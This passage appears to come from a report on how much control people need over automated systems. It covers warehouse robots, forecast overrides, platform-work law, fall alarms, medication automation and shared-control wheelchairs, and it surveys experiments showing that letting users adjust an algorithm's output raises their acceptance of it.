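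It also suggests why Kesavan and Kushwaha's merchants did better with growing products. A new part has a short sales history, so a merchant who knows which cars are selling well may have information the tool lacks. If a part has sold steadily for ten years, the data probably already reflect most of what she knows. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, likewise finds that managers can improve forecasts when past data are limited or conditions are uncertain. It adds that overrides can do harm when managers are under pressure from others or have the wrong incentives. For example, a sales manager who earns a bonus for never running out of stock has a reason to raise the forecast even if she doesn't expect demand to rise.

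Store managers depart from automatic ordering advice in similar ways. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports that they delay orders the system recommends and rush to place orders it doesn't. A manager may override the system because she has seen a delivery blocking the storeroom or because she dislikes being told when to order. The override looks the same in the records unless she gives a reason.

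People often misjudge how much to rely on an algorithm. In online experiments on forecasting demand, Maya Balakrishnan, Kris Ferreira and Jordan Tong found that participants tended to average their own estimate with the algorithm's, using similar weights whether or not they had useful information the algorithm lacked. They therefore relied on the algorithm too much when they had such information and too little when they didn't. Showing them which factors the algorithm used reduced their errors by about a quarter. A forecasting screen could do this with a line such as "includes last year's sales, excludes promotions".

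Sometimes only people on the spot can see the information that software lacks. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, a newsletter item and so a weak source, reports that managers bypassed software that assigned staff. Some complained that it recommended cutting staff after a brief drop in parcels, or moved people away from urgent work. They may have been right, but managers also have reasons to keep more staff than they need. According to a planning document quoted in the newsletter, Amazon's response was that "enforcement is our highest-leverage mechanism". Stricter enforcement would prevent bad overrides but also keep the company from finding out what its software misses.

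An override can become unnecessary once the system has the information it lacked. In 2005, a dispatcher at an air cargo company in Germany built a spreadsheet tool to compare incoming and outgoing shipments for customs, because the official programs could not exchange the data. Colleagues at other sites had built different tools for the same job. Customs then introduced software that made the comparison, so the homemade tools were no longer needed.

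Companies can find out which overrides are worth keeping by recording a reason for each and checking the result. Sixty-nine per cent of the firms that Fildes and Goodwin surveyed claimed to record reasons, but none of the four they observed did so effectively. A stricter test is to carry out some proposed overrides and block others at random, as Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did with price changes in an experiment covering 32,000 products in 12 countries. This is reasonable for prices and stock, but nobody should randomly block a worker's attempt to stop a robot.

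### Stopping a mobile robot

Someone who walks in front of a warehouse robot can't wait for a planner to change its route. Mobile robots therefore usually carry laser scanners and stop when a person or obstacle enters the protective field around them. Many also slow down when something enters a larger warning field. ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, sets requirements for detecting people and for the areas where such trucks operate.

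The field has to be at least as long as the robot's stopping distance, which grows quickly with speed:

*stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)*

A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, needs about 1.6 metres to stop. At 0.5 metres per second it needs less than 0.3 metres. Engineers add a margin for measurement errors and worn brakes, and many robots switch to a longer detection field as they speed up.

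A field of 1.6 metres protects a person standing still. Someone walking towards the faster robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.9 metres in the 1.8 seconds it takes to stop, so they can still walk into it. People can also step out from behind a shelf inside the robot's stopping distance, and scanners near the floor can fail to detect a raised fork or an overhanging load. Companies deal with these risks by slowing robots at blind corners, marking out walkways and keeping people out of the busiest areas.

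Emergency stop buttons give people control when the scanner has missed something or the robot is damaging goods. Workers need to know whether a button stops one robot or every robot in the area. They also need to be able to reach it, which is difficult if the button is on the far side of a moving machine.

The rules for restarting matter as much as those for stopping. A robot that has stopped because someone crossed its path may usually continue by itself after a short delay once the path is clear, because staff would otherwise have to restart it every time. After an emergency stop, releasing the button must not restart the robot. Someone has to check the area and give a separate start command.

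A robot standing still may be switched off, waiting for a clear path or in an emergency stop. As with a motionless windscreen wiper, a worker cannot tell which by looking. If she thinks a waiting robot is off and reaches beneath it for a fallen parcel, it could start to move and injure her. A light with a different colour for each state would warn her, if she has learned what the colours mean.

Robots can also show where they are about to go, with indicator lights or an arrow projected onto the floor. In a 2015 experiment, Ravi Chadalavada and colleagues had a robotic vehicle project its planned path, and participants rated it more predictable than when it projected nothing. These ratings are weak evidence that projection would reduce collisions, especially in a noisy warehouse with twenty robots instead of one.

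Where robots work in a closed area, people can set limits on them before entering. Amazon staff used to mark in the system which parts of the floor they would be working in. In 2019 Amazon described an electronic vest that lets robots detect the wearer from further away and slow down or change route. With the vest, workers don't have to remember to mark their area, but they depend on the vest working and on the robots receiving its signal.

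### Do robots make warehouses safer?

The best evidence on injuries suggests that collisions are only part of the problem. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared injury records from Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were about 40 per cent less common in the warehouses with robots, but less severe injuries were 77 per cent more common. A plausible explanation is that robots spare people long walks and heavy carrying, while workers at picking stations repeat the same movements faster.

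An earlier investigation by the news organisation Reveal, using Amazon's internal records from 2016 to 2019, found rates of serious injury more than 50 per cent higher in robotic warehouses. It did not account for other differences between the buildings, so the later study deserves more weight. Neither can show how well protective fields work, because neither separates collisions with robots from other injuries.

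If the pace of work causes many of the injuries, an emergency stop is the wrong remedy. A picker with a sore shoulder can stop the robot that brings her shelves, but the next one will arrive just as quickly. She needs a say in her target rate and the length of her breaks, and she can rarely negotiate these alone.

### What can a works council change?

In Germany, employees can get a say through a works council, which they elect to represent them within a company. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing or using technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads "designed" broadly, so equipment counts if it can monitor employees, even if the employer does not intend it to.

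Many logistics systems meet this test because they record who picked which item and when. If the employer and the council can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. If the employer goes ahead without agreement, the council can ask a labour court to block the system's use.

Suppose a company wants robots that bring shelves to pickers and record the time each picker takes. The works council could ask for a lower maximum rate, a pause button that doesn't count against the worker, and a ban on using individual times in dismissals. It can rely partly on its separate right to co-determine health and safety measures. This would be collective co-determination, since pickers help elect the people who negotiate the settings but don't choose their own.

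A works council's right over technical equipment depends on whether the equipment can monitor staff, not on how much control the software has over them. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff using ChatGPT through private accounts, partly because the employer could not see what they did in those accounts. A routing program that stored no data about individuals might also fall outside this right, even if it controlled every step they took. The employer would still have to inform and consult the council when planning to introduce it. Since 2021, the law has also treated an outside expert as necessary when a council has to assess AI, which helps laypeople question a supplier's claims.

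Works councils need time to negotiate, and many workplaces don't have one. They are also of little use to self-employed couriers who get their instructions from an app.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who work through digital platforms, including many couriers and delivery drivers. Its rules on human oversight and review apply to both employees and self-employed workers.

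Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee these decisions, with the competence, training and authority to override them. A platform may not dismiss or otherwise punish these staff for doing this job. The AI Act also requires overseers to have authority, but it doesn't protect them from such punishment.

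Suppose a courier delivers late for three days because of a flood, and the software recommends closing her account. Under the directive, only a human may make that decision. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, compensate her.

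Most of this control comes after the event. The courier can't use it to reject a dangerous route while she is riding, and two weeks without income is a long time. The human decision could also become a formality. Someone who has to settle 200 cases in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, which may not be enough time to find out about a flood. The requirement for enough staff should prevent this, but the directive doesn't set a maximum caseload.

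EU member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so it is too early to measure its effects on couriers. Those effects will depend largely on how national authorities interpret "enough" staff and whether they inspect the people doing the reviews as well as the written procedures.

Most warehouse employees fall outside the directive, even if software assigns their tasks much as it does for couriers. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workplaces in general. Until such rules exist, a courier may have a clearer right than a warehouse worker to have a person review an automated decision.

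## How much control do residents need over an assistive home?

In a warehouse, it is usually clear who runs the system and who works with it. In an assistive home, the resident, her daughter, a care worker and the system's supplier may each control part of it, and they may want different things.

Frau Huber, the pensioner in *agendaCPS*, chooses when she gets reminders and which doctors may see her data. Her GP checks the data regularly, and an engineer maintains the system from his office without seeing her medical data. Older people often find such equipment hard to use, so relatives take the daily measurements, which they usually can't interpret. The table shows one way control and knowledge might be divided among different people.

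| Person | What they may control | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Cancelling an alarm, who sees her data | That a sensor has failed |
| Relative | Answering alarms, taking measurements | What the doctor advised |
| Care worker | Responding to alarms, changing some settings | What happened before the shift |
| Supplier | How sensitive the alarm is, updates and repairs | How the resident actually lives |

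A supplier could truthfully claim that "the user" has full control of an assistive home when the resident has none. The user might be the resident's daughter, who can change every setting from her phone, including when the front door unlocks.

The resident's abilities can also improve as well as decline. She may manage a touchscreen well in the morning but struggle with it when she is tired. She may lose the use of a hand in a stroke and regain some of it in rehabilitation. Settings that once suited her may later leave her helpless or needlessly restricted.

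### A fall alarm with a cancel button

Suppose a woman wears a fall detector that goes off 55 times a year, 3 times for real falls and 52 times because she sat down heavily or dropped the device. About 5 per cent of the alarms are real. These numbers and those in the table below are illustrative.

A cancel period lets a resident stop a false alarm before it reaches anyone else. *Fall Detector*, a leaflet from Bolton Council in England, describes a device worn at the waist that senses an impact and the wearer's angle. It buzzes to warn the wearer that it is about to call. If she neither cancels nor gets up, it alerts a response centre.

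| What happens | Real falls reported | False alarms passed on | Share of calls that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no cancel button | 3 | 52 | 5% |
| She cancels 45 false alarms | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| She also cancels one real fall | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| The device calls only if she asks for help, and after two falls she can't | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The cancel button spares the response centre 45 calls a year and delays the remaining calls only briefly. *Fall incidents unraveled* analyses 26 filmed falls of three frail older people, who used a call alarm after 14 of them. They took 70 seconds on average to use it, and staff took another eight minutes to respond. Allowing half a minute for cancelling would add little to that wait. If an unhurt woman can't cancel in that time, the worst result is an unnecessary call.

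Cancelling the alert for a real fall is much more serious. The wearer may have hit her head and press the button just to stop the buzzing, or she may insist she is fine because she is embarrassed. The device should therefore treat a cancellation as provisional. It could accept one only when she is upright again, or ask a second time if she has barely moved after five minutes. A manufacturer testing the device under IEC 62366-1 ought to include a scenario in which the wearer cancels by reflex.

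*Colombian Stakeholder Perceptions and Recommendations Regarding Fall Detection Systems for Older Adults* reports that, among the 25 people consulted, a physical button was the most important element for switching off an alarm. Such a button is easy to find, but it is also easy to press without thinking.

The last row of the table shows why the device should call for help when the wearer doesn't respond. A device that waits for her to ask for help never raises a false alarm in this example, but it misses two of her three falls. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over 90 for a year. Of their 265 falls, 82 per cent happened when they were alone, and 80 per cent of those who fell were unable to get up after at least one fall. A wearer will not press the help button if she is unconscious, lying on her arm or too confused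 to remember it.

Calling after silence makes sense if:

*chance of a real fall × harm of leaving her there > chance of a false alarm × cost of an unnecessary call*

Without a cancel button, there are 52 false alarms for 3 real falls, so calling for help automatically is justified only if leaving a fallen resident without help is more than 17 times as bad as a needless call. With the button, only 7 false alarms go uncancelled, so it need only be a little over twice as bad, and a night on the floor is surely worse than that.

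An assistive home does not have to call an ambulance as soon as a resident fails to respond. In the *agendaCPS* scenario, Frau Huber's device asks her several times to press a button if she is all right. If she does not respond, it alerts an emergency centre. If her readings do not suggest that her life is in danger, the staff can ask a neighbour to look in first.

### Measured false-alarm rates

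Real detectors often do worse than the one in the example. *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* covers 15,500 hours of use by 16 older people. The sensor detected 12 of 15 falls but raised 0.049 false alarms an hour, or about 760, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms were real. A change in the analysis cut the rate to one every 40 hours, but someone who wore the sensor 16 hours a day would still get 146 false alarms a year.

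In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Fall Detection Device* (2016), 18 older adults tried a fall detector for up to four months. The device produced 84 false alarms and one correct one, and ten participants left the study early.

*Evaluation of an Automated Falls Detection Device in Nursing Home Residents* (Lipsitz, Tchalla and colleagues, 2016) found that only 17 of 128 alarms matched a fall that nursing staff had reported. Some of the other 111 alarms may have been triggered by real falls, because staff miss falls too. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) found that staff at a Japanese care facility for people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions had reported only 21 of the 74 falls recorded on video.

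A ceiling-mounted depth camera in the same study detected 39 of the 74 falls, and 45 per cent of its alarms were real. The residents fell about once every 85 hours, which gave the camera many real falls to detect and helps explain why its results look much better than those of the wearable devices. The published figures imply one false alarm every 133 hours. If the camera performed equally well for a woman who falls three times a year, it would detect one or two of her falls and raise about 66 false alarms, so about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real.

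Percentages in advertisements can also mislead buyers. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* reports that a specificity of 95.5 per cent meant more than five false alarms an hour, so the detector must be classifying over a hundred short stretches of ordinary movement every hour. Laboratory results are even less informative. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* lists a prototype with 100 per cent accuracy, but the test consisted of seven people acting out falls and everyday movements.

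### Confirm, undo or leave it to the system?

A medication system acts every day, so residents may soon tire of having to approve each action. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compares three versions of a system that recognises a medicine and records that the user has taken it.

In the "confirmation required" version, the user starts the recognition and checks the result before the system records it. In "auto with undo", she starts the recognition, the system records the result immediately, and she can reverse the entry. In the "fully automatic" version, the system starts the recognition and records the result, with no routine undo. All three versions warn her about a wrong medicine.

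Participants tried each version with placebos or empty containers in a research room. They took a medicine on time, responded to a reminder and picked up the wrong container. They then rated the versions from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Confirmation | Undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and control (27 people) | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Trust and reliance (27 people) | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
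| Overall satisfaction (32 people) | 4.06 | 4.31 | 3.22 |
| Interruption, where higher is worse (32 people) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |
| Number who ranked it first (of 32) | 12 | 17 | 3 |

People liked the fully automatic version least, even though it interrupted them least. It scored low on autonomy partly because the autonomy questions covered whether users could confirm decisions beforehand and easily undo actions. The automatic version allowed neither, so its low scores for satisfaction and dignity are more informative.

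The study began with 53 questionnaires, but only 32 people had tried all three versions, and 27 had answered every question on the scales for autonomy and trust. This sample was large enough to show a strong preference against full automation, but the differences between confirmation and undo were not statistically significant. Participants also disagreed a good deal about autonomy, with an agreement score of 0.18 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (everyone puts the versions in the same order).

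You and Zhou also interviewed 11 older adults, and five of them preferred full automation. They mentioned poor memory and difficulty with small screens and buttons, which made repeated confirmation a chore. Three preferred confirmation, largely because they worried about where their data went, and three preferred undo. Only three people in the main comparison ranked full automation first, so at least two of the five interviewees who preferred it either were not in that comparison or answered differently there.

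Nobody lived with the system or depended on it for real medicine, so the study can't show which version is safest. Undo helps only a resident who notices a wrong entry and remembers how to correct it, and confirmation fails if she says yes every time. The record can also mislead her family. You and Zhou warn that people may mistake taking a medicine out for swallowing it, so a daughter who sees "taken" on her phone may not ring to check.

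You and Zhou suggest that the system handle routine, low-risk actions on its own, offer undo for routine actions with serious consequences, and require confirmation for rare, serious ones, such as changing a dose. Even some interviewees who preferred full automation wanted the final say over prescriptions.

### Sharing control of a wheelchair

Care homes often refuse powered wheelchairs to residents with dementia because they might drive into someone. Shared control, in which the person and the machine both influence the same movement, could let more of these residents drive.

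*Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment* (Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues, 2016) tested three kinds of help with ten care-home residents in British Columbia. The residents were aged 62 to 98 and had mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Half had previously failed to get approval for a powered wheelchair.

- Basic safety: the chair slows within 60 centimetres of an obstacle and stops at 30. The resident has to find her own way around.
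- Steering correction: the chair steers away from an obstacle at 30 centimetres, normally without slowing.
- Automatic: the chair drives itself to the destination, and the resident can only stop it.

A researcher standing nearby simulated the chair's intelligence, using a PlayStation controller to override the resident's joystick when necessary. Each resident drove the chair 45 times across five tasks, such as entering an elevator and parking under a table, and ranked the modes after each task. This gave 50 rankings for each pair of modes.

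| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering correction or basic safety | 28 | 9 | 13 |
| Steering correction or automatic | 26 | 17 | 7 |
| Automatic or basic safety | 26 | 18 | 6 |

The preference for steering correction was statistically significant in both comparisons. Residents seemed willing to give up some control over direction to keep moving. One complained that in basic safety mode "it takes hours to get in here".

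Their preferences also depended on the task. They preferred automatic driving in the hallway, a long and often crowded route. When the automatic chair approached a table, some residents shouted "stop!" or reached out to tap the tabletop. A man with Parkinson's disease wanted automatic driving when his symptoms made movement difficult, and otherwise wanted to drive himself. A woman who often fell asleep in automatic mode worried that she would forget how to drive.

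These results come from ten people, with a human acting almost perfectly as the "autopilot" and researchers close enough to reassure everyone. They still show that people with cognitive impairment can have clear, specific wishes about control.

Other chairs blend the two inputs continuously. In simplified form:

*direction of the chair = w × resident's direction + (1 − w) × machine's direction*

A wheelchair can combine a resident's steering with its own. If her steering has a weight of 0.75 and the machine's has a weight of 0.25, and she steers 20 degrees to the left while the machine steers 10 degrees to the right, the chair turns 12.5 degrees to the left. Viswanathan and colleagues describe a system by Urdiales and others that weights each input by how safely, smoothly and directly the person and the machine drive. In tests with 30 hospital patients, it evened out differences in their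 driving. But under this rule, the residents who drive worst have the least influence, and they may not understand why the chair doesn't go where they steer.

*CoNav Chair* (2025) describes a working chair and reports that shared control was more usable indoors than manual or fully autonomous driving. The 21 people who tested the chair were healthy, so the experiment supports the technology but can't show what residents would want from it.

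### Care robots and voice assistants

*Assessing the Feasibility of Augmenting Fall Detection Systems* proposes sending a home robot to check on a resident after a fall alarm, before anyone calls an emergency centre. This could prevent many unnecessary calls, but the robot might also arrive while the resident is undressing. She should be able to decide beforehand which rooms it may enter. If a closed door or an empty battery stops the robot from reaching her, the system should respond as it would if she had not answered, and call for help.

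In 2024, Akhil Padmanabha and colleagues reported a seven-day trial in the home of Henry Evans, a man with quadriplegia who cannot speak. He moved his head to steer a mobile robot that had an arm, and also tried a version in which software helped him drive. The trial shows that someone with very little movement can direct a robot at home. But Evans had taken part in many such studies, so it reveals little about how a beginner with a failing memory would manage.

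With a voice assistant, residents don't have to use small buttons, but they have nothing on a screen to check. Talk2Care, which Ziqi Yang and colleagues described in 2024, uses a language model to collect older people's answers to health questions and summarise them for a clinician. In user studies it saved clinicians time and gathered fuller information, but these were small studies of usability and did not follow residents through a decline in memory. If the summary leaves out a symptom, the clinician may never learn of it, so the resident needs to hear or read the summary, and be able to correct it, before it is sent.

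### Protecting a resident who refuses help

Suppose a man with early dementia takes off his fall detector every evening because it makes him feel like a patient. His daughter wants to install a camera, and he refuses.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that a resident can make their own decisions unless someone shows otherwise, and an unwise choice alone doesn't show it. Capacity is assessed for a particular decision at a particular time, so a resident may be able to understand what a camera does and refuse it, yet be unable to manage their blood thinners.

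Who bears the risk also matters. One woman in the wheelchair study wanted the chair to go where she chose, "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it didn't hurt anyone. This limit is sensible because a resident who switches off his wheelchair's collision protection endangers other people in the corridor, whereas refusing a camera mainly endangers the resident himself.

The daughter should also not assume that the camera will prevent falls or injuries. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a review of evidence from hospitals and long-term care, found no confirmation that detection systems reduce either. They may still bring help sooner. In the filmed falls, people who used an alarm lay on the floor for an average of 11 minutes, compared with 28 minutes for those who were alone and did not use one, but there were so few falls that the difference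 could be due to chance. If the benefit is uncertain, overriding his refusal is harder to justify.

Carers may also prefer monitoring because it makes their work easier. The US Department of Health & Human Services addresses this in its guidance for nursing-home inspectors, which defines "convenience" as controlling a resident's behaviour with less effort and not in the resident's best interest. Inspectors must look for harm from alarms, and they may not fault a home merely for choosing not to use them.

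### Advance choices, graduated control and proxies

A resident can make choices in advance, while she still understands them. She might ask the system to call her daughter if she opens the front door at night, but never to lock the door. These instructions reflect her values, and the system can follow them when nobody can ask her what she wants, such as after she faints.

The objection to advance choices is that a resident may not know what she will want later. The woman who defended her right to choose the wrong way at first preferred automatic driving, and changed her mind within five sessions. Dementia can change a person's wishes far more. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the wishes people formed while competent should govern their later care. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that a person with dementia has present interests, which those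 wishes may harm. If a woman once asked for a locked door and now stands crying in front of it every night, Dresser's argument is stronger. Advance choices should at least have a review date, and carers should treat repeated distress as a reason to review them early.

Under graduated control, the system does more as the resident's abilities decline. This preserves the abilities the resident still has and avoids a sudden change from full control to none. The man with Parkinson's disease suggested something similar for wheelchairs: "safety first, then train, then compensate".

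Someone has to judge a resident's abilities, and a bad week with an infection can look like permanent decline. Extra help may cause some of the decline that seems to justify it, because the resident gets less practice. Each change in assistance also makes the resident's understanding of the system out of date. A wheelchair that steers differently from last week could confuse anyone, and someone with a failing memory may be unable to relearn it. Changes should therefore be rare and announced, and carers should regularly test whether they can give control back.

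A proxy, such as a relative or an appointed representative, can deal with situations that nobody foresaw. But proxies often guess wrong. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies in which representatives predicted which medical treatments a patient would want, and found that the predictions were right 68 per cent of the time. Proxies may also put their own interests first. A daughter may choose a camera for her own peace of mind, and an employee may choose whichever option saves a visit.

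Relatives often need information more than control. In You and Zhou's prototype, carers could see whether the user had taken her medicine but could not change anything. Even this reduces the resident's privacy, so she should agree to it where she can. When a proxy needs control, that control should cover only the decisions the resident cannot make, and it should expire unless someone assesses her again.

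## Does user control increase acceptance?

Geisberger and Broy claim that users' control over a system is the most important factor in its acceptance. Researchers use "acceptance" to mean several things. It can refer to what people say about a system, such as how much they trust it or whether they intend to use it. It can also refer to whether people choose to use the system in an experiment, or whether they are still using it months later.

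Attitudes and stated intentions are the easiest of these to measure, but they are weak predictors of lasting use. Someone who tells a researcher that they would let a supplier control their heating hasn't yet paid for the system, spent an evening in a cold room or seen the machine make a mistake. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 47 experiments, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran found that a medium-to-large change in people's intentions led to only a small-to-medium change in their behaviour. In the fall-detector trial described earlier, 10 of the 18 older adults who agreed to try the device left before the trial ended.

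Whether people trust a machine and whether they use it can also differ for reasons unrelated to its quality. A warehouse picker may distrust her headset but wear it every day because her employer insists, while a homeowner may trust heat pumps but go without one because she can't afford it.

### Trust in self-driving cars and smart homes

Participants in a German online survey reported low trust in autonomous systems but some willingness to use them. The 129 participants read about a fully self-driving car and a smart home, then rated each on scales from 1 to 6. Average trust was below the midpoint of 3.5 for both, though significantly higher for the home. The researchers nevertheless concluded that participants were willing to use both. When participants had to pick one, 83 chose the home and 46 the car.

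Participants were only slightly willing to use the car. Willingness averaged 3.96 among men, 3.31 among women and 3.51 overall. Women made up 70 per cent of participants, and with equal numbers the overall average would have been about 3.64.

The researchers suggest that people trust the smart home more than the car because they use it in their own home and not in public. Participants may also have been thinking about physical danger, since a car that misjudges a junction can kill its passenger. The survey can't show whether control would have raised trust, because it did not vary how much control the car or the home offered. It asked how much participants like being in control in general, and they averaged 4.56 out of 6.

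The sample was also unusual. The researchers recruited mainly through social media, the average age was 30, and all but about three participants had a driving licence. Few can have been frail or unable to drive, so the survey provides little evidence about the people who might benefit most from these machines.

### The right to adjust a forecast

Forecasting experiments provide better evidence, because participants had to choose whether to use an algorithm and could lose money by choosing badly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) studies people's reluctance to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even when their own mistakes are larger.

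Participants estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could use a statistical model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before they began, they chose whether their bonus would depend on their own estimates or the model's. The researchers randomly varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use it.

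| Experiment | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (288 people, laboratory) | None | 32% |
| 1 | Replace 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| 1 | Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% |
| 2 (816 people, online) | None | 47% |
| 2 | Up to 10 percentiles each | 71% |
| 2 | Up to 5 percentiles each | 71% |
| 2 | Up to 2 percentiles each | 68% |

The first experiment also had a group that saw every forecast and could use it freely, so these people did not have to make that choice.

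Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles attracted almost as many of them as letting them adjust by up to 10. Preferring an adjustable forecast to a fixed one is sensible, because you can always leave it alone, but a change of 2 percentiles can remove at most about a ninth of an average error of 17.5. Participants who chose the model under the 2-percentile limit moved each forecast by only 1.33 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome but did not particularly want more. They acknowledge that they tested only limits between 2 and 10 percentiles, so a smaller limit might have put people off.

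The third experiment, with 818 people online, tested whether this willingness lasts after people have used the model. In a first round of ten forecasts, some participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, some could change each one by up to 10 percentiles, and some could change them freely. Those who could change nothing were less satisfied with the process than the others. Those with the 10-percentile limit were about as satisfied as those with complete freedom.

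Participants then learned how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for a second round. Thirty per cent of those who had been able to make changes chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not been able to make them. Having some control seems to have made people more willing to give it up. However, participants who could only watch the model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had no chance to discover how poor their own would have been.

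Limited control also did little harm to accuracy in this task. In the second round, people who chose limited adjustment were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as people who used the model alone. People who chose free adjustment were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own judgment by 24.5. Participants picked their own method, so some of these differences may be due to differences between the people who chose each one.

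People wanted control over forecasts whether they came from an algorithm or another person. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, the right to adjust forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46 to 69 per cent and the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent, a similar gain.

These experiments have two limits as evidence about autonomous systems. First, participants had no information that the model lacked. A dispatcher may know that a bridge is closed, in which case she needs to change the whole route, and being allowed to move it slightly would only annoy her. Second, the longest experiment lasted two rounds of ten forecasts, which is far too short to measure lasting use.

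### Do other researchers find the same?

Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the experiment using share prices, with 157 students in Wolfsburg, Germany. When the students had no influence over the algorithm, 44 per cent chose it, compared with 69 per cent when they could change each of its forecasts by up to €5.

A third group could influence the algorithm only beforehand, by deciding how much weight it should give to the mood of the market. In this group, 58 per cent chose the algorithm. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that letting users change the output reduces aversion more effectively than letting them change the input. That is plausible, but with just over 50 people in each group, the difference between 58 and 69 per cent could easily be due to chance.

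Other research is more encouraging about giving users influence before the system produces its output. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that forecasters who can select the model and its settings may be more satisfied and change its forecasts less afterwards. They don't always choose the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst. Households in the energy projects also valued being able to set limits in advance and to override the system.

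*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people still want control when they can see how an algorithm works. In the study, 280 people were asked to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time. About half saw graphs of how each factor affected the model's prediction, and the rest saw only the prediction. Some could not change the model's predictions, some could change them by up to 50 bikes, and some could change them freely.

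The right to make changes again led significantly more people to use the model. The graphs had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Only about 180 participants had to choose whether to use the model, because those with complete freedom had no such choice to make. With so few, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten percentage points from the graphs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that control matters but weak evidence that transparency doesn't. Access to the model also helped some people do better than they or the model could alone. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had seen its predictions.

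Control made much less difference in a 2024 experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova with 292 people. Participants chose between an algorithm and an equally accurate person, and picked the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. Letting them monitor and adjust the recommendations raised the algorithm's share by 7 percentage points. This may be because participants could do the same with the person's recommendations, so control gave the algorithm no advantage.

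The finding has held up well in several forecasting tasks, but most of the participants were students or online workers paid small amounts. Dietvorst and colleagues say that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative. Professional forecasters also have to keep working with the algorithm after the experiment ends.

### A robot that asks permission

Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025), in *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, studied control over a machine's social behaviour. They showed 200 people four videos, each about two minutes long, of a coaching session with a client, a human coach and a robot on a screen. The robot had data from the client's activity tracker and calendar. It told the coach that the client had exercised. It also said that she might have been intimate with someone, based on a raised heart rate and a calendar entry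 for "date night".

The researchers varied transparency, user control and proactivity. With high transparency, the robot told the client beforehand what it had inferred. With low transparency, it told her only what kinds of data it had. With user control, it asked her before the session which information it could use. A proactive robot spoke without being asked, while the other kind waited for the coach to ask. Participants imagined being the client and rated, from 1 to 7, their trust in the robot and how appropriately it handled private information.

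| Transparency | User control | Proactive | Privacy rating | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | Yes | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| High | No | No | 2.94 | 4.10 |
| Low | Yes | No | 4.17 | 4.46 |
| High | Yes | Yes | 4.75 | 4.81 |

Average trust was 0.6 points higher in the two videos with control than in the two without, and the privacy rating was about 1.6 points higher. Asking permission raised the ratings even though the client in the scripted dialogue allowed the robot to use everything.

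The experiment varied three factors, each with two versions, but tested only four of the eight possible combinations. The robot was proactive only when transparency and control were both present or both absent. A difference in ratings between the proactive and the waiting robot could therefore come from proactivity or from transparency working better together with control, and the ratings can't be used to tell which.

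The effect of control has a similar problem. The client had control only in the videos where the robot was both open and proactive, or neither. The whole gain could come from the match between openness and proactivity, but that effect would have to be large, and control is the simpler explanation. The claim that transparency hardly matters has weaker support. When the client had control, trust was significantly higher for the open, proactive robot than for the less open one that waited, and the design can't separate the effects of openness and proactivity.

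The study also measured attitudes towards a robot that participants had never encountered and that held none of their data. Higher trust is an improvement only if the robot is trustworthy. Still, the result is consistent with the medication study, where people liked the fully automatic version least.

### Controls that do nothing

If asking permission can raise trust without changing what a machine does, a manufacturer could offer a control that isn't connected to anything. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a slider that was supposed to filter a Twitter feed by popularity. People with the slider were about 1 point more satisfied on a 7-point scale, even when the slider only shuffled the posts at random.

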